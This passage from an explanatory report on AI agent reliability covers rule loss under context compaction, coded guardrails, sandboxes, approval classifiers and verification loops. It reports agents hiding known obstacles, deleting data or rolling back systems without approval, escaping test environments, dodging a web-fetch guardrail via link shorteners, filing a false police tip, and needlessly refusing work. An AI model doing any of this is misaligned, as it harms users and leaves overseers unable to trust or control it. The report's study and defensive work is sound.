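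It's less clear what to call the behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the two models, has a section titled "Blocker Deception", while its overview uses the milder phrase "omit known obstacles". "Known" separates these cases from honest mistakes, because an agent that never noticed the missing file couldn't have knowingly left it out. But it doesn't establish that the model was trying to mislead anyone. The user with the unreconciled March invoices faces the same consequences whether or not it was.

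The tests may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and argues that unchanged scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The worry is reasonable, but test awareness does not by itself show how much more often a model fails to mention obstacles when it is not being tested.

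OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Like the airline's policy text, these instructions make the right behaviour more likely but don't enforce it. A harness can reject a claim of completion that comes without proof, as a later section describes. It can readily catch a missing file because it ran the tool call that failed and has the error message, even if the agent doesn't mention it.

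## Broken rules and irreversible actions

An agent can finish a task and report on it accurately but still break a rule, as the airline agent does when it refunds a half-used ticket. Most benchmarks score only whether the agent finished the task, so compliance with rules needs a separate measure.

Separate averages for task completion and rule compliance don't show how often an agent achieves both in the same run. Suppose an agent completes the task in 80% of its runs and follows the rules in 90%. It does both in 80% of runs if it breaks rules only when it fails the task, but in 70% if it breaks them only when it completes the task.

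The lower figure is quite possible, because rules often forbid a shortcut. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses ProgramBench, a test in which an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The agent must not use the internet, copy the original, or build its version around it. Breaking any of these rules would make a high score easier to get.

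### Four causes of a broken rule

An agent might break the airline's rule against cancelling a partly flown trip in four ways:

- It never applies the rule. The policy is in its prompt and it could recite the text, but it calls the cancellation tool without comparing any dates.
- It loses the rule. The conversation has grown so long that the harness has replaced the early part with a summary, and the summary doesn't mention flown trips.
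- It misreads the rule or the facts. It takes "any part of the trip" to mean the whole trip, or takes Monday's flight to be next Monday's.
- It puts finishing first. Its reasoning notes that the flight has left, and it cancels anyway because the customer insists.

The database looks the same in all four cases. An investigator can tell whether the agent had lost the rule by checking whether the rule was still in the model's input. To tell the other causes apart, the investigator has to rely on the model's written reasoning, which may be missing or may not reflect why the model acted.

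Models sometimes break rules they can still recite. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) had seven models develop research proposals under fixed rules and restate those rules as the conversation went on. In some runs, the model broke a rule it had just restated correctly. The measured rate depended on which model did the scoring, so it is less certain than the finding that these violations occur.

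Models can also stop following rules that are still in their context. In a software troubleshooting conversation described in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 had to include an incident number in every reply and avoid bullet points. At turn 13, all of its replies included the number, but 63% used bullet points. Of the four models with data on individual rules, three broke prohibitions more often as the conversation grew but kept following requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, showed no such difference. One possible reason for the pattern is that each reply containing the number gives the model an example to copy, while obeying a prohibition doesn't.

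Agents can also drift from their overall goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. All the agents drifted further when the task was long and the pressure adversarial. The researchers traced part of this to a growing tendency to continue patterns in the input, similar to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. The models they tested are now old, and the drift may be easy to reverse in some cases. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit on turns 2 and 3, then obeyed it again after a reminder on turn 4.

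### How a rule disappears from a long run

In compaction, a harness replaces a long history with a summary that a model writes, usually when the history fills 90% to 95% of the context window (the most text the model can take in at once). The models that Salle and colleagues tested had windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens. Some harnesses also replace old tool outputs with a short placeholder, which would remove a policy that the agent had read from a file.

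Suppose a user's first message says, "Tidy my inbox, but don't delete anything until I confirm." After compaction, the agent can reopen the inbox to see what remains to be done. But the condition about confirming appears only in that first message, so the agent can't recover it if the summary omits it. Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries lose such rules first because a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. The agent can continue without a prohibition, even though it needs the prohibition to do the task correctly.

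They tested this on ProgramBench by counting how many of its three rules each summary omitted. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were explicitly asked to include lasting constraints. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule rarely returns. Part of the rise may come from a changing mix of runs, because only runs that were summarized many times contribute to the later figures and the models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

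The benchmark scores showed little sign of this. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Starting later reduced the number of compactions from more than 15 per run to about one or two in some cases. Scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on a benchmark where agents replicate research papers, but not on ProgramBench.

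However, losing the rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, because agents that cheated on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues point out that breaking a rule may itself make an agent less likely to restate it.

Estimates of how often summaries lose rules vary widely. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints users had set. That 81% includes descriptions of what to build, of which summaries lost only 6%. They lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted rules into long conversations and found that summaries kept 17% of them on average.

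The test conditions explain at least some of this difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues often inserted a rule into a history stitched together from several conversations, and they mainly tested open-weight models as summarisers. The share of rules kept ranged from 0% for simple methods, such as keeping the last five turns, to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini in its best setting. But on 126 rules from real software issues, no method they tested kept more than 29%. No single loss rate applies to all agents, but a prohibition given once at the start of a long run is clearly at risk of being lost.

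A rule can become ineffective in other ways, especially when several agents share a task. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for cases where a rule no longer governs the action that matters, even if it still appears in a prompt or summary. For example, an agent with permission only to read a database might pass its findings to another agent that treats them as permission to change the database.

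### What agents do once the rule is gone

An agent that has lost a rule may still never break it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent had a working delete tool and had to suggest emails for deletion under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted user message told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. In 100 runs, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

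In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. In one task, a company rule forbids emailing anyone outside the company, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. No model broke a rule when it could see the full history, but after one compaction of that history, models broke rules in 30% of runs. When Chen left the rules out from the start, the figure was 47%.

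In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents summaries that either kept or omitted the rules. They tested five models on simulated jobs, such as restoring a broken system or ordering from a supplier, and every job had a permitted way to finish.

| Experiment | Runs that broke a rule the summary kept | Runs that broke a rule the summary omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 2 of 25 | 28 of 75 |
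| Chen, 81 compacted runs | 0 of 18 | 40% of 63 |
| Ying and colleagues, four kinds of job | 0 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

In the first two experiments, the summaries that lost the rule might have been worse in other ways too. Ying and colleagues' design rules this out, but their 87% figure doesn't measure how often a real summary would omit the rules. That figure also comes from four jobs they chose because violations were common there. Across all ten jobs in that part of the study, it was 62%.

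In one job, the agent had to prepare to roll back a live system to an earlier version and then wait for the release owner's approval. When the summary left out the approval requirement, the agents carried out the rollback in all 25 runs. Ying and colleagues call this "loss of control", which seems a strong term when the agents no longer had a way to know about the requirement. Still, the agents rolled back a live system without asking, when a careful employee might have checked first.

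The same study tested whether urgency makes agents put finishing the task ahead of following the rules. In six other jobs, agents broke a rule in 28 of 300 runs with the rules in view. The published totals imply 13 violations in the 150 runs without time pressure or similar demands, and 15 in the 150 runs with them. When the rules were missing, pressure raised the rate from 49% to 61%. Pressure therefore seldom led agents to break a rule they could see, though a deadline is a fairly mild form of pressure.

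The model that writes a summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. Chen had three models continue from each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. These figures are rough because each pairing had only 15 runs, but an operator who has another model write the summaries to save money should test that model too.

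The effect of compaction also depends on the kind of rule. It raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. The airline's rule on flown trips is company-specific, since nothing in a model's training would make a refund look wrong.

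Developers can help keep a rule in view by putting it in the system message, which holds their standing instructions and which harnesses commonly resend in full after every compaction. In Chen's test, compaction did not raise the violation rate when the rule was in the system message, but raised it by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message. For rules that users add later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy out any lasting rule and attach the list to every summary. This kept over 90% of the rules, and models then chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice tests.

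An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. In the inbox experiment, repeating the rule immediately after compaction cut the number of runs with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

### Unsafe actions in 2,518 runs

Most of the experiments above gave agents an opportunity to break a specific rule. Rahman and colleagues instead audited all 2,518 of their ordinary benchmark runs, including those that solved the task, to see how often agents do something dangerous. Their main judge, a language model, flagged 65 unsafe actions. It classified all of them as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

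The most common types were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another run, also scored as solved, the agent killed the process recording its session.

Unsafe actions were rare. The runs contained about 75,600 steps, and fewer than one in a thousand was unsafe. Even if each unsafe action occurred in a different run, only 2.6% of runs would contain one. Of the roughly 1,150 solved runs, between 3 and 14 contained an irreversible, destructive action. This count is a range because the two judges disagreed. An operator who runs an agent thousands of times should still expect some destructive actions if the agent has similar access and nothing blocks it.

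Human annotators marked 54% of the unsafe steps as correct because they were judging whether a step led away from a solution. Deleting someone else's data to free disk space, for example, can help an agent complete its task.

Dangerous commands don't always look dangerous. Many of these actions were overwrites, and a command that overwrites a valuable file can look like any other write. It therefore seems plausible that a keyword scan would have missed 77% of the actions, as the paper reports, but that figure is less certain. The paper also says that a keyword scan proposed the candidates the judges reviewed, and a scan can't miss most of the actions it proposed. Either there were two different scans or the description is incomplete.

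The audit provides little evidence about whether agents forget rules over time. Memory and context errors made up only 1.2% of all mistakes, but the software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, far fewer than the runs that Salle and colleagues compacted many times. A forgotten rule would also not have been labeled a mistake if breaking it helped solve the task.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

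In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, posted that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. She wrote that she had to run to her computer. The software itself let the agent delete email without requiring confirmation each time. Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment on this case. Their results make compaction a plausible cause but can't establish what happened in Yue's run.

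Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a wider range of cases. In these cases, Claude models had access to live websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that required a token or a fee. They also found a gap in an existing guardrail, using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

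According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields empty. A harness that let the model read websites but blocked it from submitting forms would have prevented this. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and it has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. Outsiders can't check much of the account because Anthropic named none of the organisations and gave few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

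Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July. OpenAI had just revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Fortune (2026) reports, Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from inside a test. Claude had the tools and instructions for a hacking exercise, but no reliable block separated the exercise from real systems.

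Anthropic's findings show two of the four causes together: Claude tended to dismiss or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of its task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a case in which the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. A rule against attacking real systems would not have helped much if the model had convinced itself that they weren't real.

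Yue's case can't show how often such deletions happen, because nobody knows how many people have asked OpenClaw to tidy an inbox and lost nothing. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 47,000.

That figure comes from cybersecurity tests at one company and includes only the escapes to the open internet that the reviewers found. It also depends on how many of those runs offered an easy way to escape. An agent can do damage without escaping, for example by deleting emails from an inbox it has access to.

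## Limits on what an agent may do

The airline agent can refund a half-flown trip because the rule against it exists only in the prompt. A few lines of code that run before the cancellation tool can block such a refund, as long as the booking record is correct.

### A rule in code, step by step

Take the customer who flew out on Monday and asks on Wednesday to cancel. The model has overlooked the first flight date again, but this time the harness tests the call before running it:

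1. The model sends a tool call to cancel the booking.
2. The harness holds the call, reads the booking from the database and compares each departure time with the current time.
3. Monday's flight has left, so the harness doesn't run the tool. It returns an error instead: the customer has already flown part of this trip, so transfer them to a person.
4. The model receives the error as the result of its step and calls the transfer tool.

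If no flight had left and the ticket had qualified, the harness would have run the cancellation, and the model's input would have contained no mention of a check.

The check works because step 2 uses the booking record, not the model's account of it. A tool that asked the model to fill in a field called "already flown?" would only repeat the model's mistake. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) builds on this principle. Its gate (the code that allows or refuses each call) takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages. It also requires a new "yes" from the customer for each change. Each decision takes about three millionths of a second.

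Telling the agent why a call was refused helps. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, ran five Qwen models on τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks with two versions of a gate. One version only told the agent that the call had not run. The other also named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With bare refusals, agents often sent the same call again. Reasons and hints cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%, which is still low, partly because some of those actions had no permitted version.

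### Code and judge models

A second language model could do the same job by reading the conversation and deciding whether the cancellation should go ahead. Such a judge can apply rules that nobody knows how to write as code, but it can also make the same kinds of mistake as the agent. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 calls that coded rules had already classified, and the two disagreed on 77. In 30 of those cases the judge had got a plain fact wrong. For example, it declared four bookings too old for the 24-hour cancellation window when the customers had made them 23 hours earlier. The code was wrong in three cases. Another 43 depended on how to read the policy, often on whether one "yes" can cover several changes, and one remained unresolved. (The sample deliberately included many violations, so these numbers aren't error rates for ordinary use.)

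A judge can still be a decent guardrail. When Yu and colleagues put one in front of the airline tools, agents solved 47.2% of tasks, compared with 47.6% under the coded gate. But the judge needed 347 extra model calls over 250 runs, and the average run took 37 seconds instead of 21. The results also depended on which model was the judge. With a local model as judge, agents solved only 16% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32% under the gate.

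Code can provide a guarantee that no judge can, but only under certain conditions. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that their gate allows a call only if the written rules permit it. This protects an airline only if the rules match what the airline wants, the gate has accurate booking data, and every call that matters passes through the gate. If the agent had a second tool that could edit the booking database directly, the customer could still get the refund, even though the proof would still be valid.

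### Which rules fit into code

Hong and colleagues considered six kinds of coded guardrail:

| Kind | Airline example |
|---|---|
| Check on a call's inputs | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the customer who is asking |
| Fixed format | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Required order | Block all other tools until the agent has verified the customer's identity |
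| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
| Confirmation by code | Have the harness, not the model, ask the customer before a cancellation |
| Fixed reply | After a cancellation, show a preset summary instead of the model's own text |

They then sorted 126 requirements from three policies and judged that code could enforce 93 (74%): 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. Most of the 93 need only simple checks. Checks on a call's inputs covered 81% of the enforceable airline requirements, and only five of the 93, all medical, needed the more demanding methods that track the order of events or the flow of information.

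The 74% figure probably doesn't apply to agents in general. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one. They had also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found only seven with rules precise enough to check, and six of those were for agents with a narrow job. Listing the forbidden actions in advance is much harder for an assistant that can run any command on a computer.

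The requirements that code couldn't enforce fell into four groups. Some concern tone, such as a rule that the medical assistant stay neutral. Some forbid invented information, and code generally can't tell whether a sentence has support. Others govern how a conversation proceeds, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. The rest require common sense. For example, the airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and it isn't obvious whether "this has ruined my holiday" counts as asking.

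An operator can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can enforce. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". However, a customer who asks for "something for my trouble" would then get nothing.

### Zero violations by construction

Hong and colleagues ran agents on all three benchmarks with and without enforcement. In both conditions the full policy was in the prompt.

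| Benchmark | Model | Runs with a violation, no enforcement | Tasks solved, no enforcement | Tasks solved, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The share of runs with a violation ranged from 20% to 78% across the conditions tested. The 78% comes from medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to get the agent to break a rule and the agent had only general-purpose tools. The highest figure on ordinary tasks was 52%.

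With enforcement, violations fell to zero everywhere, but this was guaranteed because the same code blocks violations and counts them. The result doesn't show that agents followed the whole policy, since the count excludes requirements that code can't express and would miss violations of any rule that the programmers had coded wrongly.

Each benchmark scores task success separately, so the change in task success is a real measurement. The gains were statistically clear for the car and medical assistants (p < 0.01), but not for either model on the airline tasks, where GPT-5's two-point gain is one task out of 50. GPT-4o broke more rules than GPT-5 and gained more from enforcement, as expected if the gains come from blocked mistakes, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

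Yu and colleagues avoided the circularity by scoring their gate with a separate set of handwritten rules. Their agent ran on Gemma, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. The gate reduced the share of the agent's database changes that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two rules that the gate didn't contain, one of them about where a refund may go. The starting rates depend a lot on how strictly one reads the confirmation rule. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, they drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the gate reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

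### Rules that block the wrong call

A gate enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules, and some of the results were faulty. One retail clause tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past this step.

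A simple program can find this kind of fault by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. When Yu and colleagues switched off all such checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

Other faults appear only in use. A telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The extracted rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The researchers caught the error by replaying recorded conversations through the gate. The rule refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. Operators could test handwritten rules the same way if they have records of successful runs. Replay missed a fault in one airline rule, which refused some basic-economy customers a cabin upgrade that the policy allows.

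### What limits cost

One would expect an agent with limits to get less done. Yu and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the work:

| Work | Tasks solved without the gate | Tasks solved with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, one attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline, all five attempts | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Retail, one attempt | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
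| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The last four rows come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Their figures are for runs without an attack. Only the losses on Slack tasks and on email, calendar and file tasks are statistically clear. On airline tasks, the gain is statistically clear for pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4 but not for pass^1 or pass^5.

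The Slack result follows from the rule that provided most of the protection. The agent could post to a channel, invite a person or open a link only if the user had named it. The attackers' success rate fell from 70.5% to zero, but the rule also blocks much of the legitimate work, which involves people and links that the agent has to look up. In one of the banking tasks, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the recipient's account number appears only in that file. An attacker's account number would also appear only in a file, so the rule blocks both payments.

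LeanGuard, the gate by Sankar and colleagues, changed task success less. When its refusals included reasons, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% on retail tasks but rose from 68.8% to 71.2% on airline tasks and from 73.3% to 75.8% on telecom tasks. Overall success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.21). When refusals gave no reasons, overall success fell to 68.9%, and that drop is probably real (p = 0.007). Some of the retail loss may come from one rule that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's retail policy, which caused 158 refusals. The gate also had few bad outcomes to prevent. Without it, only 28 of 1,390 runs contained a forbidden call that took effect, although this count leaves out missing confirmations.

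Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, found a similar trade-off with a coding agent. AgentGuard is a set of 15 rules drawn from records of past failures, and the agent loads the relevant ones into its prompt. One rule is not to change a failing test unless the task calls for it. The rules don't block any actions, so AgentGuard isn't a guardrail in the sense used here. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks, each with a trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file, and ran each task three times with the rules and three times without.

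With extra rules given only as instructions, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as editing unrelated files or reporting unsupported results, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share that finished all the legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%, which could be chance (p = 0.2). The agent also became overcautious, needlessly refusing or abandoning legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules and in none without them. The share of runs that got everything right still rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The reviewers could see which runs had the extra rules, which may have influenced their labels.

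### When a limit helps

These results make more sense if we separate the runs that a limit interrupts into two groups. Let a be the share of all runs in which it blocks an action and the task would otherwise have failed, and let r be the chance that the agent then succeeds. Let b be the share in which it blocks an action and the task would otherwise have succeeded, and let s be the chance that the agent still finds a permitted way to finish. If the limit has no effect on the remaining runs, then

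change in success rate = a × r − b × (1 − s).

Suppose a gate interrupts 30% of runs. Two-thirds of those would have failed without it, and half of them now succeed, which adds 10 percentage points to the success rate. The other third would have succeeded, and 70% of them still do, which subtracts 3 points. The net gain is 7 points.

A limit helps most when breaking the rule would have made the task fail anyway. This is common in the airline benchmark, where an improper cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state and the run fails. On Slack, however, most blocked actions in attack-free runs were legitimate steps in the task, and the agent had no other way to finish.

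The airline benchmark may also overstate the benefit of limits. Yu and colleagues applied the same ten rules to an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, and its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. Over 250 runs, the number of database changes it made fell from 413 to 28. With the rules in place, 117 runs succeeded. At most 28 of those could have included a change, so at least 89 succeeded without one. The right outcome in those runs was to leave the bookings alone, so an agent that can hardly change anything scores well. An airline whose customers mostly make valid requests should expect a smaller gain.

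How much a limit seems to reduce the success rate also depends on what counts as success. In retail, 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate broke a rule that doesn't affect the benchmark's score. If only successes without a violation count, the gate raised the rate from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of that gain disappears if one "yes" may cover several changes, because the rate without the gate is then 47.1%.

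The values of r and s depend on what can happen after a refusal. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, tested this with a system that writes briefings on Korean companies and must not give investment advice or reveal internal record numbers. They used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout and compared three ways of enforcing the rules, with 120 runs of each. In 30 of those runs, the question was designed to provoke a violation.

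When the rules were only in the prompt, all 30 attempts to provoke a violation succeeded. A separate filter that could pass, edit or refuse an answer let no violations through, but it withheld 32 answers, so only 88 of 120 runs produced something useful. A check built into the harness also let no violations through, and it produced a useful answer every time because it replaced any bad answer with one assembled by code from approved facts.

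The filter was less overcautious than the 88 suggests, since 28 of the 32 withheld answers were to the provocative questions. Its main weakness was that it had no substitute for a withheld answer. The experiment also concerns text, where a safe substitute is easy to prepare. An agent that is not allowed to cancel a booking needs another permitted action, such as the transfer to a person.

A limit that is never triggered has no effect on success. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 288 runs of a test with planted attacks and never proposed an unauthorised change, so the guard had nothing to block. This is a good result for the model on those tasks, but it can't show whether the guard works.

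### Narrow permissions and sandboxes

The simplest limit is to withhold a tool. An agent that can't cancel bookings needs no rule about which ones to cancel. Narrower tools also help. When Hong and colleagues replaced their medical agent's two general tools for sending web requests with eight specific ones, without any coded rules, the share of runs with a violation fell from 39% to 23%. The share of tasks solved also fell, from 64% to 59%, but rose to 67% once they added the rules.

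Withholding every tool that changes something is a much blunter limit. Sankar and colleagues gave agents read-only access on DTap, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attacks. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required a change, success on them stayed at about 75%. Read-only access also can't prevent harm from what the agent says. All 289 attacks that still succeeded did so without changing any system, for example by getting the agent to misreport a bill.

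Permission settings are often too coarse for the rules people want. A setting can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", which depends on the contents of the files being committed. Developers write instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a file called *CLAUDE.md*. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules in such files and used an automatic classifier to estimate that 16.6% had a matching built-in control. The true share is probably much lower, because human annotators confirmed only about a third of the matches they checked.

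A sandbox restricts where an agent's actions can have an effect, without judging each action. A coding agent in a sealed copy of a project can delete every file without harming the original. However, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The isolation can also have flaws, as the escape of OpenAI's models in July showed. A sandbox would do very little for the airline agent, because the agent's job is to change a database outside it.

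### Human approval

A person who approves each action can apply the rules that code can't express, but only if they read what they are approving. Claude Code users accept 93% of its requests according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. This difference suggests that people approve commands without reading them, but doesn't prove it, since most commands are harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission checks.

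An experiment provides more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so people at work may well be more careful. But the decline within sessions is consistent with repeated requests wearing down attention.

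Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these requests with checks by a classifier, which is itself a language model. The agent can read files and edit the current project without a check, but most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't see tool results, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower pass with written reasoning decides whether to block it. If an action is blocked, the agent receives the refusal as the result of that step, with an instruction to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the run ends.

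The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It did somewhat worse in Anthropic's earlier test on actions that agents had really attempted, missing 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

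False alarms occurred in 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. If they were independent, an agent that made 500 such calls would have about an 87% chance of at least one. This is a good reason to return the refusal to the agent instead of ending the run.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, although it did publish the unflattering 17%.

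According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Without auto mode, most users would probably have approved commands by habit or run them with no approval at all, and a judge that misses one dangerous action in six is better than either. It is a poor substitute for someone who reads each command carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Requiring human approval only for those changes would avoid the long series of requests that tired the testers, but it might not be enough, since even early in a session they approved about five dangerous commands in six.

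## Checks on an agent's results

A limit can stop an agent from refunding a half-used ticket, but it doesn't ensure that a permitted action produces the right result. An agent can fill a spreadsheet column with a formula that uses the wrong cells without breaking any rule. A program or a person has to check the numbers to catch that error.

Checks of this kind usually run as a loop. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes the one that Leni, a company selling an AI business analyst, uses for spreadsheets:

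1. Act: the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, edits the workbook and saves it.
2. Observe: the harness recalculates every formula in LibreOffice, an ordinary spreadsheet program, and reads the values back through separate code.
3. Compare: a small model trained for this job compares the values with the user's request and flags any mismatch.
4. Correct: after a flag, the agent makes a targeted fix and the harness observes again. The loop runs at most twice.

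The second stage exists because the code library that the agent uses to write formulas doesn't calculate them, so the agent may never have had the actual values in its input. The third stage ensures that the evidence is used, since agents in failed runs often ignored it even when they had it.

### When a check helps

Dastidar describes a verifier with four rates. The catch rate c is the chance that it flags a wrong step, and the fix rate r is the chance that the agent then repairs the step. The false-alarm rate f is the chance that it flags a correct step, and the breakage rate b is the chance that the needless correction damages that step. If each step is right with probability p before the check, then after it the probability is

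p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

The first term covers correct steps that survive the check, and the second covers wrong steps that the agent repairs. Over n steps the success rate is (p')^n, with the same assumption of independent steps as p^n. For a task of 50 steps and p = 0.98:

| Check | c | r | f | b | p' | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 0.980 | 36% |
| Catches few errors | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0 | | 0.983 | 42% |
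| Catches most errors | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | | 0.992 | 67% |
| Catches most errors, with false alarms | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.977 | 32% |

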